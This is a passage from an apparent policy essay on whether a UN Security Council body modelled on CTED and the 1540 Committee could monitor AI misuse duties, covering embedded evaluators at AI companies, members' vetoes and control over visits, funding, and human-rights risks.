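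The article also describes how, in 2017, the Council required every state to build systems for collecting biometric data such as fingerprints, although no universal binding rules governed their use. It asked states to do this "responsibly" and "properly" without defining either word, and the CTC's guidance on privacy came later. Anyone drafting AI duties should worry about repeating this sequence. If the Council made model testing compulsory before specialists had agreed on how to test, assessors would spend the first years checking whether states had met the requirement without an agreed description of what it involved.

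CTED looks at AI mostly as a tool for propaganda and recruitment. According to Xinhua's *Terrorism becomes more fragmented and diffuse* (2026), its head, Natalia Gherman, told the Council in September 2026 that advances in AI were helping extremists find and recruit young people with more speed and precision. Hungary raised the same concern during its assessment, describing AI-made videos, fake users and propaganda in many languages. This appears in the assessment report's section on threats, but the executive summary does not mention AI. UNOCT, UNODC, the World Customs Organization and Europol sent experts to Hungary. That team would be well suited to assessing work on smuggling or terrorist finance, but not to finding out whether a model can help make a pathogen.

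### The evaluators already inside the companies

A UN monitor might not need to do its own technical work if it could rely on others, as CTED relies on aviation experts. In the autumn of 2026, two leading American developers gave outsiders more access than before.

Anthropic went furthest, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

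OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. All four publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks | Six METR staff, plus other evaluators with less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Outside auditors that each company hires |
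| What they can see | Much the same as employees, in METR's case | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | Not yet known |
| The company's control over publication | Narrow redactions of METR's reports, but no veto | Redactions and requests for delay | Not yet known |

The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers more companies. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against are settled, and it is too early to judge them.

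METR's first weeks with its new access are the best evidence so far of what an embedded evaluator can do. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR also said that the company's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. Its willingness to contradict its host in public shows that it is doing more than lending its name. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, so readers have to trust METR about the reasons for its conclusion.

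A UN team in a country like Norland could make good use of such an evaluator, but it would first have to ask what the evaluator wanted to see and could not, what the company cut from the report, and whether the company could end the arrangement at any time. METR's published assessment was about the speed of AI research. A team that wanted to know whether a model could explain how to grow a pathogen would also need results from a test of that ability, by METR or someone else.

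Embedded evaluators check for themselves, which is much better than relying on a government's own account. But the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the company's invitation, unlike inspections under a treaty. The six companies in the White House accord are all American, so the accord gives a UN team no information about Chinese developers. A Chinese official might not accept an American nonprofit's assessment of an American company, however good it was.

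A government could fix some of this by law. Norland could require its developer to admit a qualified evaluator and give the testing office the uncut report. The UN team could then read the report in that office, talk to the evaluator without the company present, and leave without a copy. The team would need at least one member who could tell a one-day test from a two-week one. It would give the committee in New York its judgement of whether the testing was serious, without anyone having to send the committee's fifteen member governments a list of the model's most dangerous answers.

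## How far Security Council members control the monitors

The fifteen members of the Security Council choose which states CTED visits, can rewrite its reports before adopting them, and decide every few years whether it continues. They control the 1540 Committee's Group of Experts more tightly, because the experts need the committee's permission to attend meetings abroad.

| Decision | Who takes it | Who can stop it |
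|---|---|---|
| Renew a monitor's mandate | The Security Council, with at least nine votes | Any permanent member, or seven members together |
| Appoint committee chairs | All fifteen members | Any member |
| Choose which states CTED visits | The CTC, by consensus | Any member |
| Amend and adopt a visit report | The CTC, by consensus | Any member |
| Fill posts in the Group of Experts | The 1540 Committee, by consensus | Any member |
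| Approve the Group of Experts' trips | The 1540 Committee, by the no-objection procedure | Any member |
| Set the budget | The General Assembly | No single member, though large contributors can pay late |

Elected members can block committee decisions only until their two-year terms end.

### Committees without chairs

A committee's chair calls its meetings, reports to the Council and follows up unfinished business. According to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the elected members and the countries about to join the Council draw up a list of proposed chairs, then send it to the five permanent members for final approval. Members treat the list as a package, so nobody gets a post until everyone agrees on all of them. They are supposed to reach a provisional agreement by 1 October of the previous year, but have never done so.

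Members did not agree on the 2025 chairs until 29 May of that year. Panama, which chaired the 1540 Committee, later said that the committee could not fully begin its work until then.

Members had more trouble agreeing on chairs in the next round. The United States objected to Colombia chairing the committee on Haiti sanctions, apparently because of tension between the two countries' presidents. Colombia gave up its claim in December 2025, but by then members were arguing about Iran. Western governments hold that UN sanctions on Iran came back into force in 2025, along with the committee that oversees them. Russia and China say the sanctions ended for good that October, so they will not accept a list of chairs that includes one for the Iran committee.

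Colombia suggested appointing the Iran chair separately. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made concessions on this, but Russia and China apparently disliked the plan because it required the disputed committee to meet. On 19 August 2026, the ten elected members and five incoming ones called the delay the longest in the Council's history, according to the Latvian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies by the Elected Members* (2026). Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group said that Russia was retaliating for the return of the sanctions, with China's implicit support (quoted in Massoud, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, 2026). Russia's ambassador blamed Western members for refusing to reconsider sanctions that Russia thinks are outdated.

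It is unclear whether members agreed on a chair in the autumn, but one appointed in December would serve for only a few weeks. The great powers were no closer to agreement. On 5 December, António Guterres called the Council "paralysed" by their divisions, which had also kept it from choosing the next Secretary-General, according to Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026).

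While a committee has no chair, the country holding the Council's monthly presidency acts as caretaker and does only the urgent work. Presidents have little time for more, and some members think carrying on as normal would remove the pressure to agree on a chair. A caretaker may also refuse a task on national grounds. In May 2026 China chose not to circulate a report on the Iran committee's work, and Colombia circulated it after taking over the presidency in June.

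The CTC also relies on its vice-chairs. The UN Security Council (2025) named France, Pakistan and Russia to these posts for 2025, with Algeria as chair. With nobody in these posts, a state that misses its deadline for reporting back may hear from no one. CTED's staff kept working, however, and visited countries from Tajikistan in February to North Macedonia in November.

The chair of an AI committee would presumably be negotiated in the same package as the other chairs, so a dispute about Iran or Haiti could leave the committee without one. Security Council Report suggests giving every committee a vice-chair whose Council term runs into the next year, and who would take over automatically if members had not agreed on a chair by 1 January.

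### Visits to the wrong places?

In November 2025, Amar Bendjama, the Algerian ambassador who chaired the CTC, told the Council he was grateful to members for letting the committee work "in full unity". Russia, one of the vice-chairs, said the committee's work that year "cannot be called effective", according to an automatic transcript from the UN (2025). It complained that members had not agreed on a list of visits for 2025, had held far fewer full meetings, and were behind with open briefings that they had approved in earlier years.

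CTED had nonetheless visited eight states since November 2024, presumably states the committee had approved earlier or individually. Four were in Europe, three were in Africa, and the other was Turkmenistan, in Central Asia.

Bendjama told the Council that Africa accounted for more than half of the world's terrorist incidents and victims. Speaking later for Algeria, the ambassador added that the continent received only a small fraction of counter-terrorism resources, and regretted that the committee had not even managed to organise a visit to the Sahel and West Africa. Chad is in the Sahel, so the ambassador may have meant a trip by the committee's own members, or one to the countries further west where attacks are spreading.

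Council members may not be to blame for all of this. A visit needs the host's consent and reasonable safety, and Norway can offer both more easily than Mali. Russia also said it wanted to prioritize the most vulnerable regions, above all Africa. If members agree on the region and still cannot approve a list, they are probably arguing about particular countries.

It is even harder to see how members use their power over visit reports. CTED does not publish the drafts it sends to the committee, so outsiders cannot compare them with the adopted texts to see what members changed.

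### Empty posts and blocked trips

In March 2026 the Group of Experts had six members instead of nine as it was starting to update the matrices of every UN member state for the 2027 review. Greece told the Security Council that filling the vacancies was long overdue. France, Latvia, Denmark, the United Kingdom, Russia and several others said much the same.

Even when all members want another expert, they can disagree about whom to appoint. Pakistan, for instance, wanted the committee to consider merit, expertise and geographical rotation, criteria that could easily favour three different candidates. Any member can hold out for its preferred candidate.

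Members disagree more openly about the experts' travel. According to Security Council Report, the United States complained in November 2025 that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional and subregional meetings. The following March, the United Kingdom said that "unwarranted objections" were still keeping them from events on particular regions and themes. The experts did travel, and the committee took part in 26 outreach events in 2025, but one government was helping to decide which events they attended.

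Security Council Report does not name that government. Russia is the most likely one, because it argued in both debates for keeping the experts under close control. Russia says it helped write resolution 1540 and wants every country to carry it out. But it still objects, as it did in 2022, to any oversight role for the committee, on the grounds that this would exceed the mandate the Council agreed. It also says the experts "cannot act autonomously" because they answer only to the committee.

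This concern has some merit, because a government that accepted the committee as a source of help could reasonably object if the committee began to judge its compliance. But an expert who attends a regional workshop on export controls isn't judging anyone. The United States also pointed out that the Council had agreed to this kind of outreach in resolution 2663, which Russia co-sponsored.

In March 2026 Russia said that members should not bring terrorism, sanctions or the development of new technologies into the 1540 Committee's work, an objection that would directly affect AI. Russia also wants the committee to limit its cooperation with the two terrorism committees to exchanging information and coordinating visits.

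China was more open to the subject. It named AI, 3D printing, gene editing and synthetic biology as sources of risk, and said all countries should stop non-state actors from misusing them to spread weapons. But it assigned this work to governments, and asked the committee to respect each state's wishes. China might therefore have some sympathy for a proposal to add a row on AI to the matrix, but the proposal could still fail if Russia objected.

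### Renewals, vetoes and money

When a monitor's mandate is about to expire, a permanent member can end its work by vetoing the renewal. Russia and China did this on 17 September 2026 to the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran, as Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports. Eleven members voted to keep the panel, whose mandate had nine days left.

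Russia used its veto in 2024 to end the panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea. The panel's last report had documented several breaches of those sanctions by Russia itself, according to *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026), a commentary critical of both governments. This is a worrying precedent for monitoring AI misuse, because a permanent member was able to shut down a monitor that had caught it breaking the rules.

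The Security Council has renewed CTED's mandate every time so far, but the last renewal came close to the deadline. The United States, which drafts the Council's texts on counter-terrorism, discussed the renewal draft with the other permanent members before showing it to the full Council on 5 December 2025, 26 days before the mandate was due to expire. Thirteen members objected to the draft's end date of March 2028, and Pakistan later sided with them.

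The compromise, resolution 2810, left CTED's tasks as they had been since 2021. (The summary line of the UN's *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts* (2025) describes this as a one-year renewal, but the text below it gives the correct end date, 5 January 2029.)

The other members thus persuaded the United States to accept nine months more than it had wanted, but not the usual four years. The new date falls fifteen days before the current American presidential term ends, so the same administration will probably negotiate the next renewal. The 1540 Committee has a longer mandate and does not face this risk until 2032.

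CTED is funded from the UN's regular budget, which the General Assembly approves, so the Council's members cannot cut CTED's funding on their own. But the United States and China are the largest contributors to that budget, and when either pays late, the UN may have to delay hiring and travel. The budget is already shrinking, as UNOCT's cut for 2026 showed, and cutting a few of CTED's visits would be an obvious way to save money.

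A monitor that took donations would depend less on the regular budget but more on its donors. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *The rise of counter-terrorism at the United Nations* (2021), a briefing critical of the UN's work in this field, reports that UNOCT grew from six staff in 2017 to 181 in 2021. The regular budget paid for only eight of those posts, and most of the voluntary money came from Saudi Arabia and Qatar. An AI monitor could probably raise money quickly from AI companies and the governments that host them, but it would then have to assess its own donors.

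### When the assessed state sits on the committee

Somalia was a member of the Council, and therefore of the CTC, when CTED visited it in 2025. A member under review can help decide the wording of the report on itself unless it chooses to step aside. Permanent members always have this advantage, while elected members have it only during their two-year terms.

The United States and China, both permanent members, hosted limited visits in 2019, but neither appears to have released the report on its visit. No permanent member was among the eight states on Bendjama's list or the countries that CTED announced visiting in 2026, which included Italy, Jamaica and Lebanon.

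Members' control over the monitors matters less for terrorism, because many of the states with the greatest need for better controls are poor and have no permanent seat. It matters more for AI, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and those two states have the most power over the monitor. If an assessment found that the American government never checked its developers' safety tests, the report would go to a committee that included the United States, which could hold it up under the CTC's rules until the wording changed. If China insisted on keeping the criticism, the committee might adopt nothing. Alternatively, the two states might agree to soften each other's reports.

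Neither the United States nor China has asked for such a monitor. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that Kratsios, the White House adviser, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" at the Security Council's debate in September 2025. China wants the UN to be the main channel for rules on new technologies, but it also says that states are mainly responsible for implementing resolution 1540, and it opposes what it calls the abuse of export controls in the name of non-proliferation. It might well support UN rules on AI without supporting UN assessors.

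A year after Kratsios spoke, the United States was discussing AI with China directly. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported that the two governments would hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

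The talks are consistent with what Kratsios said. A government can refuse to give an international body authority over its companies and still make a deal with a rival, particularly if each side does its own checking. Such a deal could make both countries safer, but it would give other governments no reports to read and would not require a DNA firm in a third country to screen its orders.

The two powers might later take an agreement to the Council and ask it to make the terms binding on all states, much as the permanent members did with resolution 1540. They would then write both the duties and the monitor's mandate, and would have good reason to keep the monitor's powers over them weak.

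### The cost to human rights

Greater compliance with a Council resolution is not always an improvement. Resolution 1373 required states to criminalise terrorism, but it did not define the term or specifically require the new laws to comply with human rights. Governments could therefore write offences broad enough to cover their critics.

The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung briefing argues that counter-terrorism has supported wider security controls and authoritarian rule in several countries, including Egypt, the Philippines and Tunisia. Tunisia is also the best documented case of a state acting on a CTED recommendation. Both can be true, because a government may use one new law against people who finance bombings and another against its opponents. The briefing doesn't show how much of the repression resulted from the Council's demands, and some of these governments would surely have found another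 justification for it.

The Council mentioned human rights more often in later resolutions, but according to the briefing, most of this language was a mere formality that changed little in practice. CTED's recent work suggests that the language has had some practical effect. Its team asked about human rights in Canada, and the CTC told Hungary to narrow a terrorism offence that could cover political protest, although the Hungarian report appeared almost 25 years after resolution 1373.

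Duties to prevent AI misuse could cause similar harm. A government that had to stop people using AI to build weapons might order AI companies to keep every conversation and hand over any that looked suspicious. It could then search the same records for journalists' sources or plans for a labor strike. Because open-weight models can run on private computers, some governments would claim they needed to search people's devices. The DNA screening duty creates a list of who has bought what, which carries a smaller risk of the same kind.

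Limiting the offence to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would help. Rules on what data a government may collect and how long it may keep it would also help, if the Council wrote them into the first resolution. Assessors could then criticise a country for doing too much as well as too little, and they would need to be able to do both for the first test-case duty.

### Whether a directorate would hold up better

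CTED has coped better than the 1540 Committee's Group of Experts with the troubles of the past two years. It made visits throughout 2026, although its own committee had no chair for at least eight months. Its staff are UN employees, so Council members do not have to agree on each appointment, as they do for the Group. Its size also helps, since three vacancies removed a third of the Group but would have removed less than a tenth of the forty or so experts CTED had in its early years.

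Those advantages mostly protect against delay and neglect. A directorate still needs members to approve its visits and adopt its reports, and any permanent member can veto its renewal. It also costs more, so it has more to lose when the UN cuts spending.

How tightly Council members control a panel probably depends more on its subject than on the size of its staff. Another small panel, the team that monitors UN sanctions on al-Qaida and Islamic State, travels widely and held three regional meetings with heads of intelligence and security services in 2025. Russia told the Council that it wanted the team's country visits to continue, and at the same meeting insisted on strict limits for the 1540 experts. All five permanent members regard al-Qaida and Islamic State as enemies, so none has much reason to obstruct the team.

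AI duties that dealt only with terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction might get some of the same goodwill. No permanent member's interests would be threatened if a team went to Tavia, the imagined country with no AI developer, to ask how its police would handle a student making a toxin. But asking to see safety tests in California or Hangzhou would threaten the interests of the United States or China, and either could keep out forty experts as easily as nine.
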